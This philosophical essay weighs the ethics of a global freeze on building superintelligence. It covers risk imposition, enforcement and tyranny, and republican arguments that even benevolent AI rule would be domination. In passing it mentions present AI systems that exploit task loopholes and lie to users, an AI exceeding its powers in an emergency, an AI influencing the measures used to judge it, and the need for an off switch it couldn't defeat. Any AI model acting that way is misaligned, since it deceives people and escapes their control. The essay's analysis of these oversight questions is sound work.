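Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, asks when anyone may expose another person to danger. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can sometimes override it. It isn't enough for the total benefits to exceed the total risks, because a factory could then poison its neighbours if the rest of the country gained more than they lost. Requiring each exposed person to benefit from each risk would be too strict, since it would rule out driving that puts strangers at risk without benefiting them.

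Hansson proposes letting people exchange risks. I accept the danger from your driving because I may drive too, and people who live near one factory use what another factory makes. But a society that exchanges risks could still give one class the safe jobs and most of the benefits, and leave the other only slightly better off than it would be without any society. He therefore concludes that others may expose a person to a risk only within a social arrangement that shares risks and benefits fairly and leaves her better off.

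A company racing to build a superintelligence would struggle to meet Hansson's standard. It can't offer other people the same freedom in return, as drivers do, because every additional developer adds to the danger. It may promise cures for everyone, but a farmer in Kenya has no claim on its products and no way to hold it to the promise. The same project might be acceptable if governments guaranteed everyone a share of the benefits and the risk were small enough that everyone stood to gain. The standard therefore counts against building superintelligence on present terms, but doesn't rule it out forever.

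### Both sides impose something on others

Like the developers, who haven't asked the people they might kill, supporters of a freeze haven't asked the people who will die because a cure came too late. Requiring everyone's consent can't settle the matter. Hansson observes that if everyone could veto every risk, you could stop my driving and I could stop your coal fire, until society came to a standstill. In a dispute over a freeze, the two sides' vetoes can't both succeed, because either developers go ahead or somebody stops them.

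The two cases differ because developers would be creating a danger, while the freeze would withhold a benefit, and most people think killing is worse than failing to save. But the freeze would also prevent willing people from developing the cure, which is more like stopping a doctor at the patient's door. It isn't much of a defence for either side that it doesn't want the deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick at someone from a tall building with throwing it down without checking whether anyone is below. The careless thrower is less wicked, but a bystander may still stop him.

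Since both sides impose something serious, it is reasonable to compare how much. Suppose that building a superintelligence now has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. Suppose also that it would otherwise produce a cure that saves 2 million lives a year, and that the narrow freeze would delay this cure for its full 20 years. If both losses are spread evenly across the population, the expected deaths are as follows:

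| | Building now | Freezing for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| All expected deaths | 82 million | 40 million |
| Among people who refused that option | 57.4 million (the 70% who want the freeze) | 12 million (the 30% who reject it) |
| Among people who accepted it | 24.6 million | 28 million |

On these figures, developers would impose nearly five times as many expected deaths on unwilling people as the freeze would. To find the risk r at which the two imposed losses are equal, set

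r × 5.74 billion = 12 million,

which gives r ≈ 0.0021, or about 0.21 per cent. If the risk is higher than that, building imposes the greater loss. If we count every death, whether or not the person accepted the risk, the figure is 40 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.49 per cent. Looking only at unwilling victims favours the freeze because its supporters have accepted most of the deaths it would cause.

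The comparison ignores the difference between possible and certain deaths. The figure of 57.4 million is an average, based on a 99 per cent chance that superintelligence kills none of these people and a 1 per cent chance that it kills them all, while the 40 million deaths from the delay are certain in this example. Hansson explains that comparing expected deaths works well for something like seat belts, because with so many accidents the number of deaths ends up close to the average. It works much less well for a single decision about human survival that can't be repeated. This is a reason to distrust the precise threshold, but it doesn't show which way to adjust it.

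The total also doesn't show how heavily the loss falls on some people. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Releasing it means 10 expected deaths instead of 0.9, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to sacrifice the repairman. A man with an incurable disease is in a similar position under the freeze, because he faces almost certain death so that everyone else can avoid a 1 per cent risk.

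Some of the assumptions are also generous to one side or the other:

- The freeze might reduce the risk without eliminating it. If it only halves the risk, the break-even risk doubles to about 0.42 per cent.
- Superintelligence might not produce the cure. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that it would, the break-even risk falls to about 0.10 per cent.
- Extinction would kill children as well as the old and ill. If each victim of extinction lost 40 years of life and each patient lost 10, counting years instead of deaths would lower the break-even risk to about 0.05 per cent.

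The comparison also leaves out people not yet born and assumes that life without superintelligence is otherwise safe. Scott Alexander disputes that assumption in *Pause For Thought*, his 2023 summary of a debate about pausing AI. He puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent. But he thinks that without AI, the chance that engineered diseases kill us or society is in severe decline within a century is more than 50 per cent. He expects these dangers to take a few generations to reach crisis level, so they count more against the broad freeze than the narrow one.

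### When people dispute the risk

Supporters will say that 0.21 per cent is far below what many experts believe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. They also cite the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has said 10 to 25 per cent. These are informed guesses, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency, and Scher and colleagues chose them to support their case.

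To reject the argument, an objector has to be very confident that these guesses are wrong. Even if she thinks there is a 97 per cent chance that the danger is imaginary and only a 3 per cent chance that the risk is 10 per cent, the overall risk is 0.3 per cent, which is still above the break-even figure.

This argument would justify unreasonable bans if supporters could use it without evidence. Someone could invent a 0.3 per cent chance that a new particle accelerator will destroy the Earth and demand that physicists close it. The precautionary principle, which appears in several treaties and in European law, is stricter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, authorities may act before anyone has proved a danger, but they need scientific grounds for suspecting one. Supporters can point to present AI systems that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, although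 their developers have tried to prevent this. This shows that developers don't fully control the systems they have, but it is weaker evidence that a much more capable system would kill everyone.

The evidence needed to justify a freeze depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If an airline suspects a serious engine fault, it should ground the plane, because a needless delay is much better than a crash. A needless 20-year freeze could lead to 40 million deaths, so its supporters should need stronger evidence than the airline does. They don't need the near certainty that scientists require before putting a claim in a textbook, since by then it might be too late to act. A well-founded suspicion might justify the first five years. Each renewal should require a stronger case, because researchers will have had time to look for the danger and test ways of controlling it.

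Developers who say they have already checked that their technology is safe should expect others to remain cautious. Hansson describes a man who has examined a revolver and would ordinarily say he knows it is empty. If someone points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no. The developers may be sincerely confident, but their technology puts other people at risk as well as themselves.

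Sincerity doesn't give an objector the right to go ahead, just as a driver who honestly believes he is sober may not drive drunk, but it does affect how others should treat her. They may shut down a dangerous training run without treating everyone who worked on it as a criminal. Punishing her for believing the danger is exaggerated would be wrong even if she is mistaken.

### Whether enforcement would lead to tyranny

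Some people who take the danger seriously still oppose a freeze because they fear what enforcing it would require. In the debate that *Pause For Thought* summarises, Matthew Barnett argued that temporary moratoria sometimes become permanent, as the one on above-ground nuclear tests did. He thought a pause with no set end would either collapse or need increasingly harsh international pressure, and that it probably couldn't become permanent without a global police state. Nora Belrose argued that most such treaties fail and that one which succeeded would involve some degree of global tyranny. She also predicted illegal laboratories and a temptation to go to war with countries outside the pause before their research got too far.

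The technical argument for this fear is strong. If training methods keep improving at their recent rate, the sixteen chips that now need two years to reach the MIRI draft's upper limit could match that result in about 18 minutes a decade from now. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued, and that monitoring them would not be "morally desirable". Their restrictions on research would affect few people, since they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the relevant skills. Watching these specialists is much less oppressive than watching everyone with a laptop, but if the research continues in secret, governments will be tempted to watch everyone.

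Alexander calls it silly to worry about a world dictatorship here. Treaties usually fail because states don't sign or comply with them. Ordinary people may dislike AI enough to support a ban, but he expects them to turn against the ban when it interferes with their laptops or gaming computers. Another participant, David Manheim, replied to Belrose that most treaties do some good even when they fall short, and that none has yet led to global tyranny.

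That is reassuring about democracies, where voters can object, but less so about a government that already spies on its people and would welcome an international reason to track researchers. And if Alexander is right that the usual failure is a treaty that doesn't work, objectors have a different complaint, that they would lose the benefits of AI while someone else built a superintelligence anyway.

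Scher and colleagues answer that racing carries "far greater authoritarianism risk" than their treaty. A private company would probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company could control the system, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic and military power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly argues that whoever controlled a superintelligence built by a national project would have an overwhelming advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier. A race would also encourage secrecy, so the public would have little chance to set limits beforehand.

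This is a good answer to anyone whose only alternative is an unregulated race, but many objectors want something else, such as rules that prevent any one company from getting too far ahead. Quintin Pope, who took part in the same debate, considered concentrated power the greatest threat from AI. He wanted to help smaller laboratories catch up, and he opposed regulation that would leave AI to a few supposedly safer companies. People who fear losing control of AI won't like more laboratories near the frontier, but Pope's position shows that someone can reject a freeze because he opposes tyranny.

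The danger of tyranny depends mainly on how long the freeze lasts and who is monitored. A 20-year freeze that involves policing large data centres and a small profession is much less threatening than an indefinite one that extends to people's homes. Supporters could bind themselves to the less threatening kind by stating in advance which enforcement methods they will never use. The freeze should end if it can no longer work without those methods.

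### Whether shared interest would be enough

Katzke and Futerman think little enforcement would be necessary. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to win a race to superintelligence, which are that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. On those assumptions, a country that is falling behind has reason to attack its rival's data centres before the rival finishes the project. The winner might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower, or lose its democracy to the few people in charge of the system. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

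They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better when p exceeds 1/9, about 11 per cent. Inspections could therefore miss a lot and still give both sides enough confidence to stop.

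The result changes if a state expects to gain more from racing alone. If it would get 12 points instead of 2, racing is better whatever its rival does, and it won't stop however much it trusts that rival. A government that thinks superintelligence is easy to control will see the situation this way. Katzke and Futerman adopt their assumptions for the sake of argument, and their conclusion applies only to states that believe the race is dangerous. The objectors who most need restraining are those who don't believe this. Even for states that do believe it, Katzke and Futerman suggest that the threat of war might be "enforcement enough", so restraint would still rely partly on the threat of force.

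Their argument gives supporters a practical reason to persuade before they compel. If public evidence convinces the American and Chinese governments that neither could safely win, most of the need for enforcement between them disappears. Enforcement would then mainly target the smaller states and companies that remain unconvinced, which are easier to stop without a war.

### How much force the danger can justify

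Refusing to join a freeze is different from building a superintelligence. Under the harm principle, others may stop a dangerous project but may not punish a government for its opinion. A state among the 43 with no large data centre and no plan to build one should face nothing harsher than controls on what it can buy. Each step that Scher and colleagues propose, from export controls through sanctions to disrupting the work directly, needs its own justification because it harms different people.

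Denying supplies is the easiest measure to defend, because nobody is ordinarily obliged to sell a stranger the parts for something that might kill the seller. It becomes harsher when the coalition controls every source, and harsher still when the controls cover phones or hospital equipment. The coalition should therefore deny only the chips and machinery that could support a large training run, and let outsiders rent supervised computing for ordinary uses. As *Pause For Thought* points out, withholding chips from a country like China would only slow it down a little, because its own chips would eventually be good enough.

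Sanctions go further because they harm people who have nothing to do with the project. A general trade embargo would make even the freeze's 800 million supporters in the refusing states poorer. The coalition should first sanction the companies and officials responsible for the project, and it should never restrict food or medicine. It should also state what would end the sanctions. If the government stops the training run but the sanctions continue because it still won't sign the treaty, the coalition is punishing it for its opinion.

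Armed force is far harder to justify. The UN Charter allows it only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run hardly counts as one. Even if states set the law aside, they would need good evidence that a particular project was close to producing a superintelligence. Under the MIRI draft, anyone who exceeds its training limits is presumed to be trying to build one, but that presumption would not be nearly enough. States would also need to have tried every milder measure that might work in time, and to expect the attack to succeed.

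They would also have to count the deaths the attack might cause. Suppose bombing a data centre would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, preventing 8.2 million expected deaths. If the attack also had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war that killed 200 million people, it would be disproportionate, because it would cause 10 million expected deaths. These figures are invented, and for two nuclear powers they may well be too optimistic. Sabotage kills fewer people at first, and Alexander mentions Israel's inventive methods of slowing Iran's nuclear programme. But he warns that great powers sabotaging each other would risk a wider conflict.

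Attacking one data centre might also achieve little. If the developers have copied their methods and trained replacements, the attack delays the project by only months, and the survivors move the work somewhere better hidden, with a new reason to finish it. Supporters should weigh this before deciding that force is the last resort.

### What objectors are owed

Even when supporters of a freeze may legitimately compel an objector, she keeps some claims against them. Hansson says that a person's right need only be overridden, not cancelled, for others to expose her to risk. The same should hold when supporters override her objection to a freeze. A surgeon who must break a patient's rib to restart his heart still has to treat the rib. Supporters can use what they gain from the freeze to repair some of the damage they do, and Hansson's standard requires them to share those gains fairly.

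Patients will be the hardest group to compensate. Money can pay to retrain a chip engineer or help a poor country build clinics, but it can't replace a cure that would have saved someone's life. Supporters could fund cheaper ways of saving lives, such as vaccines and mosquito nets, and might save as many people as the delay kills, but most of those saved would be different people. The coalition therefore also owes the patients who lose by the delay a serious effort to cure their diseases without superintelligence, for instance by exempting medical AI from the freeze and funding more research.

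A hearing lets objectors put their case to the people making the decision before they are bound by a rule or penalized, while a review lets somebody else decide whether those people acted fairly. If the review body depends on the governments that run the freeze for its budget and appointments, it will hesitate to rule against them.

People judging an actual freeze could use the following checklist:

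| What objectors are owed | What it requires | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The ban covers only work that could lead to superintelligence, and supporters justify each extra restriction separately. | The list of forbidden subjects keeps growing, or inspectors begin searching ordinary people's computers. |
| Public evidence | Supporters publish their reasons and say what findings would change their minds. Independent scientists, including opponents, can examine anything too dangerous to publish. | Each renewal relies on secret findings, or good safety results make no difference to the decision. |
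| A hearing | Objectors speak before the decision and receive a written answer. | Penalties come first, or every objector gets the same reply. |
| Independent review | A body outside the control of the freeze's leaders and of the AI companies can suspend a rule or penalty. | It never rules against a powerful state, or the state ignores it without consequence. |
| Compensation | Supporters pay those who lose most, including people in refusing states. | Payment arrives years late, or goes only to governments that signed. |
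| Shared benefits | Everyone has access to safety research and to the AI tools that remain legal. | Hospitals in leading countries use medical AI that hospitals elsewhere can't obtain. |
| An end date | The freeze lapses unless voters renew it, and it can't run beyond 20 years. | Its leaders extend it without a vote, or change the conditions for lifting it just as researchers are about to meet them. |

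Late compensation is the least serious of these failures, because supporters can still pay it, with something added for the delay. If they hide the evidence or abandon the end date, objectors can no longer tell whether the danger still exists, and only that danger justified compelling them.

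## Compare coerced objectors with people under AI rule

Supporters of a freeze fear both extinction and AI rule, in which humans survive but an AI system holds final power over them. Suppose a superintelligence took over, treated everyone kindly, and banned the same research as the freeze. Someone who objects to the freeze would lose the same work and economic growth under either ban, and she would have agreed to neither. She may reasonably ask supporters why these losses would be a catastrophe under AI rule but acceptable under a freeze that other people voted for.

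If the losses are equal, any difference must come from her relationship to whoever imposes them. That relationship is the main subject of the republican tradition in political philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party.

### Freedom without a master

Republicans think freedom requires more than the absence of interference, which is all that the most familiar account requires. A slave with an indulgent owner may do as he likes, but only because the owner allows it. The seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney held that a man is a slave even if he "serves the best and gentlest man in the world". *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the republican tradition to AI, points out that such a slave will probably shape his behaviour to suit his master because he expects trouble otherwise, so the master controls him without interfering.

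Republicans call this condition domination, which means being subject to a power that you don't control and that can interfere in your choices. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses it to test governments in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019). He argues that good results don't make a state legitimate, because a benevolent despot might produce them too. A ruler's good character isn't enough either, because even a virtuous ruler can lose his virtue or fail to act on it, so his subjects still depend on his will.

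Consent doesn't solve the problem. In ancient Rome, a foreigner might agree to become a slave so that someone would take him to live in the city, but he would still have a master. Majority rule isn't enough either, since a state that always does what the majority wants may dominate the people who want something else.

Pettit concludes that citizens must share control over the state equally, and have enough of it that nobody has grounds for resentment when the state makes a decision she dislikes. Republicans have traditionally tried to achieve this without giving anyone a veto, by dividing power among bodies that check one another and exposing all of them to elections and public challenge. In return for their share of control, people who oppose a legitimate state's laws should challenge them only within the system, which can include breaking a law publicly and accepting the punishment.

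Pettit's theory is about states and their citizens. He treats resident foreigners differently because they are formally free to leave. Nobody could leave a worldwide freeze, so by his reasoning whoever imposed it would owe everyone on Earth the control that a state owes its citizens.

Some versions of a freeze would clearly give some people no say in the rules that bind them. In 1766 the British Parliament gave in to American complaints and repealed a tax called the Stamp Act, but it also declared that it had full power to make laws binding the colonies. Pettit thinks this declaration helped enrage the colonists because it left them dependent on Parliament's goodwill. Under the MIRI draft treaty, a Kenyan researcher would depend on the United States and China in much the same way. She might approve of every rule their council had made so far, but neither she nor her government could vote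 on the next one.

### A friendly superintelligence would still be a master

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if computers ever took control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and might, with luck, become their pets. Many people who worry about this want to make sure that a superintelligence would be friendly and keep caring about human interests. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that this wouldn't be enough, because people under a kind superintelligence would still be in the position of pets.

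Robert Sparrow starts from a definition in Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*. One party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for our good would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. He sees some merit in the suggestion that the AI could instead ask us what we want and carry out our decisions, much as a civil service does, but he insists that power must be "hostage to reason" in two ways. Rulers must justify their actions to the public, and the public must be able to stop them if it isn't convinced, ultimately by overthrowing them. People who fear superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any such attempt, in which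 case we would get our way only for as long as it allowed.

The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that will certainly never want to harm us. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits, but he thinks we would still be unfree because the AI could harm us if it wanted to. Only an AI that couldn't act against our interests would leave us free, and he doubts that anyone could build one. If we made an AI's motives permanent, we also couldn't correct any mistakes in them.

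He adds Pettit's test for relations between free citizens, which is whether they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. We could hardly do that with a superintelligence, and we would have a strong incentive to keep it happy in case it stopped treating us well.

Sparrow concludes that if research might produce a superintelligence, we should reconsider doing it. His conclusion helps supporters of a freeze, but if they use his argument against AI rule, they must also apply it to their own institutions. He doesn't treat freedom as the only thing that matters, since he allows that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets.

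### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps:

1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. In that case, we should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist, since it could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
4. We should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

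Morgan Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God. A perfectly good God would still have power over us that we couldn't control. We couldn't overthrow God or meet God as an equal. If the argument works, it seems that we should all hope God doesn't exist. People who would like God to exist therefore have to reject one of the premises.

Someone who has no such wish can accept the result. The comparison also raises a problem for Sparrow, who doubts that an AI unable to want certain things would be a genuine agent. Luck replies that most of us are unable to want to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents.

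Luck himself rejects the first premise. He thinks we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop us for good reasons, which he calls optimal freedom. In one of his examples, a superintelligence gives humanity great wealth, and people become so decadent and fearful that they decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. The AI prevents the massacre only if it can act against human interests. An AI with that power dominates us, but Luck thinks the world is better with it. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children because removing it would deprive the children of intimacy and care.

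The example of the aliens shows that someone should be able to stop humanity from committing an atrocity, but not that they should also hold final power over everything else. A constitutional court can stop a majority too, and in most countries people can eventually replace the judges. Luck could answer that decadent humans would replace the judges first and then attack the aliens. That is a fair reply, and it means that letting people dismiss their guardian also leaves them able to do something terrible.

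God is also a strange model for a machine that a company might build. A perfectly good God by definition won't abuse power, but people would have to find out whether an AI was good, and they might find out too late. Luck himself isn't especially confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. He says only that if it were, our loss of freedom wouldn't make its existence bad.

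In a short reply, *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call his approach highly problematic if we understand how a superintelligence works, and even more so if we don't. The second claim is easier to accept, because we can't tell whether a system we don't understand is limiting our freedom for good reasons.

The coalition that runs a freeze could also use Luck's argument, claiming that it dominates objectors for good reasons. Neither side can settle the matter by claiming to be benevolent, because the objector needs to know whether anybody can check the claim.

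### Whether people could check a superintelligence

According to Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, theories of government have tacitly assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. In his example, a central bank's governors know more about money than legislators do, but legislators, with the help of staff economists, can question them, see whether inflation is near its target, and appoint someone else. If the bank explains itself badly, the other two checks still work. All three depend on somebody being able to judge how well the bank is doing, so with a superintelligence they would probably fail together.

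Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning from reasoning that no human could follow. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend, although its maker kept the method secret. People could have examined the method if the maker had published it, but publishing wouldn't help if no human could follow the reasoning. We might then judge a superintelligence by its results, as patients judge a doctor, but it could influence the measures we used.

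A defender of AI rule may complain that these tests were bound to condemn any ruler much cleverer than its subjects. Rost answers that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions. That shows they are fair to institutions run by humans, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about much cleverer rulers. His better answer is to state the democratic assumptions openly and ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the AI or with the theory. He thinks the theory has no good account yet of how people could control a ruler that permanently outclasses them.

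Secrecy under a human freeze is the more curable problem, because independent scientists could understand whatever its technical body kept from the public.

### One researcher under three regimes

Suppose Amina, the Kenyan researcher, is 40 and develops better ways of training general-purpose AI. Each of the three regimes bans her field. Suppose also that the narrow freeze gives everyone an equal vote and honours the terms owed to objectors, and that the AI is sincerely benevolent.

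| | Narrow freeze | Broad freeze | Benevolent AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal standing | No other person has more say than she does. | She is equal to her contemporaries, but the founders have decided for everyone born later. | All humans are equal to one another and subordinate to the AI. |
| A vote | In years 5, 10 and 15. | At most once, at the beginning. | Only if the AI holds one and respects the result. |
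| Power to contest | An independent body can suspend a rule or penalty. | She can protest, but no institution can lift the ban. | The AI hears her complaint and decides it. |
| Reasons given | Other scientists can check them. | They may be a century out of date. | They may be excellent, but she can't check them. |
| Reversibility | The ban ends when it loses a vote, or after 20 years. | People would have to rebel or stop enforcing it. | It ends if the AI wants it to. |
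| Exit | None from the central ban. | None. | None. |
| Material welfare | She may be poorer for up to 20 years. | She and her descendants are poorer permanently. | The same by assumption, though in practice she might be much richer. |

The option to leave doesn't favour the narrow freeze, and material welfare may count against it. The comparison assumes that people lose equally under the freeze and under AI rule, but a superintelligence could ban Amina's research, do its own and distribute the cures. If she cares mainly about health and comfort, she has good reason to prefer AI rule.

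Under the narrow freeze, she keeps a share in the decision. She can publish an article calling for the ban to end, help a scientist who is checking the evidence, and campaign before each vote. She could also disobey openly, for instance by refusing to register her chips and accepting a fine. But civil disobedience couldn't extend to training a superintelligence, because others would have to live with the result, whatever punishment she accepted. If she loses every vote, she will be 60 when the ban ends. She may never return to her career, but the people who stopped her will no longer have the power to do so.

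Under the broad freeze, the objector loses most of this. Pettit considers a robot without a will of its own that governs exactly as citizens wish. He objects that unless people could decide whether to keep it, later generations would be subject to the will of whoever installed it. The same is true of a permanent ban with no procedure for ending it. A century after the founders die, inspectors who dislike the ban may still enforce it to keep their jobs. Pettit thinks a state can dominate people in this way even if no individual official does.

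Amina's remaining advantage over people under AI rule is that her rulers are human. Even a dictator needs inspectors, soldiers and clerks to enforce the freeze, and if enough of them refuse, his orders have no effect. Since the broad freeze is illegitimate on Pettit's theory, she has no duty to keep to lawful protest, and she would be permitted to seek a new regime if doing so wouldn't cause too much harm. She might reasonably keep the ban on superintelligence after the old regime fell.

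A superintelligence with its own robots and factories would not need anyone's cooperation. It could give Amina a vote every five years and honour the result, but only because it chose to. Human rulers can also cancel elections, but they have to persuade many people to cooperate.

This difference could shrink if the freeze's leaders use existing AI to watch researchers and automated weapons to stop them, because they would then also need fewer people. A council with a thousand loyal engineers and a very good surveillance system might be almost as hard to remove as a superintelligence. Supporters who want to keep the difference should therefore keep enforcement dependent on many people who could refuse.

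### Whether an outvoted objector has any control

Amina might reply that all this makes little difference to her, since she has lost her laboratory whether or not the arrangement is democratic. One vote among several billion won't decide anything, and she may belong to a minority that loses every time. She can't stop the majority any more than she could stop an AI. Pettit himself accepts that a majority can dominate the people it outvotes.

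The objector is right that she has almost no control alone, but the same is true of everyone who voted to stop her. She has an equal share in the control that people exercise together. In the test cases, 70 per cent of people favour the freeze. If votes match those opinions, just over two in seven supporters would have to change their minds to end it. Under AI rule, the AI could keep the freeze even if all of them changed their minds.

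That answer is convincing only if people might change their minds. If the same nations lose every vote whatever scientists find, then it is mostly independent review, published evidence and the end date that must protect the objectors from domination. If those fail too, the objectors are dominated, and supporters of the freeze should admit it. The objectors would still have a practical advantage over people under AI rule, because their rulers would be humans who depend on other humans.

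Building a superintelligence without permission could also subject billions of people to a power they can't control, so Amina's complaint against the majority would be more persuasive if her own plan gave other people more control over their lives.

### Crueller and more partial human rulers

The comparison so far has assumed that both regimes behave well, but human governments often don't. They torture prisoners, favour their friends and punish whole populations for what a few people did. A benevolent AI might never lose its temper or take a bribe, and it could give a farmer in Kenya the same attention as a minister. Luck quotes Pettit wondering whether only god-like or "machine-like creatures" could sustain the republican government he recommends.

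Pettit's case against virtuous rulers also depends partly on human weakness. He accepts that the case would be weaker if rulers couldn't lose their virtue or act against it, though he calls that supposition fantastical. It is fantastical for humans, but people who want to build a friendly superintelligence are trying to make it true of a machine, and nobody can rule out in principle that they will succeed.

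There is no complete answer to this. Someone being tortured by a human government would be better off under a kind AI, and it would be callous to tell her that at least her torturers can be overthrown. Domination is one evil among several, so a freeze that jailed and starved its objectors could be worse for them than rule by a kind AI.

But it is unfair to compare the worst humans with the best AI. If the AI were cruel too, or merely mistaken about what is good for us, nobody could correct it. Cruel human rulers quarrel, grow old and depend on people who may turn against them. If rebels had a 10 per cent chance each decade of bringing down a cruel council, it would more likely than not be gone within 70 years, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. This is only mildly reassuring, because one family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and a cruel world council would have no free countries outside it to shelter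 its opponents.

The choice therefore depends on how sure people can be that an AI is benevolent before they give it power they can't take back. If they could be certain, Amina might sensibly choose the AI over a bad freeze. If she chose it over a fair, narrow freeze, she would permanently give up her share of control to escape a ban that lasts at most 20 years.

### What majority support changes

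Some people might welcome AI rule. Luck quotes Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak saying that we want to be "the family pet". If a majority may impose a freeze on Amina, she can ask why a majority couldn't put an AI in charge of everyone.

Toby Ord's classification of lasting dystopias helps to explain what a majority adds. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world in which civilisation survives "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, has an entry that explains his three kinds:

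- **Undesired:** nobody wants it, but people can't coordinate to end it. In an example from Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks the rules. Everybody hates this, and it continues because each person fears the others.
- **Enforced:** some people want it and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
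- **Desired:** most people want it, although it contains little of value. Nick Bostrom imagines a brilliant civilisation of machines that all lack consciousness, so that nobody is there to enjoy it.

If Bostrom is right that permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe, the broad freeze, with its 70 per cent support, would begin as a desired dystopia. If its supporters died and their grandchildren disliked it, but a small ruling group kept it going, it would become an enforced dystopia. Eventually even the rulers might hate it, but each state might go on punishing violations for fear that the others would punish it for stopping. The ban and the inventions that people lost would be the same throughout.

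Whether a future is a dystopia therefore depends on what makes life valuable, not on majority support, and moral theories disagree about what does. According to the EA Forum entry, classical utilitarians might count even a permanent world of comfortable present-day lives as a dystopia, because it would fall so far short of what was possible. By most other standards, a kind AI that kept everyone healthy and happy wouldn't produce a dystopia in Ord's sense, but people would still be living under a master. Ord's three kinds of dystopia depend on how many people want the arrangement, while Pettit's test is whether the people living under it can control it.

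Support means that fewer people live under something they reject, which matters a great deal. It may also be evidence that life is tolerable, though weaker evidence under AI rule than elsewhere. People might praise the AI because they depend on it, like a slave who learns to please his master. The AI could also influence what they want, perhaps without their ever noticing.

Support still doesn't give a majority the right to install a permanent ruler. The Roman who sold himself into slavery at least decided only for himself, but if 70 per cent voted for AI rule, they would be choosing a master for the other 30 per cent and for everyone born later. Christiano's argument for majority rule also excludes this, since he denies that a majority may take away anyone's equal say. Even a unanimous vote would bind only the people who took part, and they couldn't change their minds afterwards. Most of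 this criticism also applies to the broad freeze, but not to the narrow freeze, because the losers can vote again.

A vote to end the narrow freeze wouldn't be a vote for AI rule either. A majority might think superintelligence had become safe enough to develop under ordinary law and still want humans to govern. If ending the freeze would in practice put an AI in charge, the minority with that fear would lose far more than Amina did, and they wouldn't get another vote.

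People might also arrive at AI rule without voting for it. Rost describes how legislatures could give an AI power over one problem, see that it did well, and then give it power over another. Each decision might be democratic, but together they could leave elected governments with little to decide. An emergency could speed this up, since few people would object afterwards to an AI that had exceeded its powers to end a pandemic.

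The arrangement Rost examines is meant to prevent this by limiting the AI to a stated job, such as checking compliance with a treaty, and by requiring regular votes on whether to keep it. Humans would have the legal power to suspend or dismiss it, but he warns that this power means little if they can't use it. They would have to keep enough trained people and working institutions to do the job themselves, even after years in which the AI had done it better. They would also need an off switch that the AI couldn't defeat. If they had all this, a majority could vote for the arrangement without giving objectors a permanent master, because the AI wouldn't hold final power.
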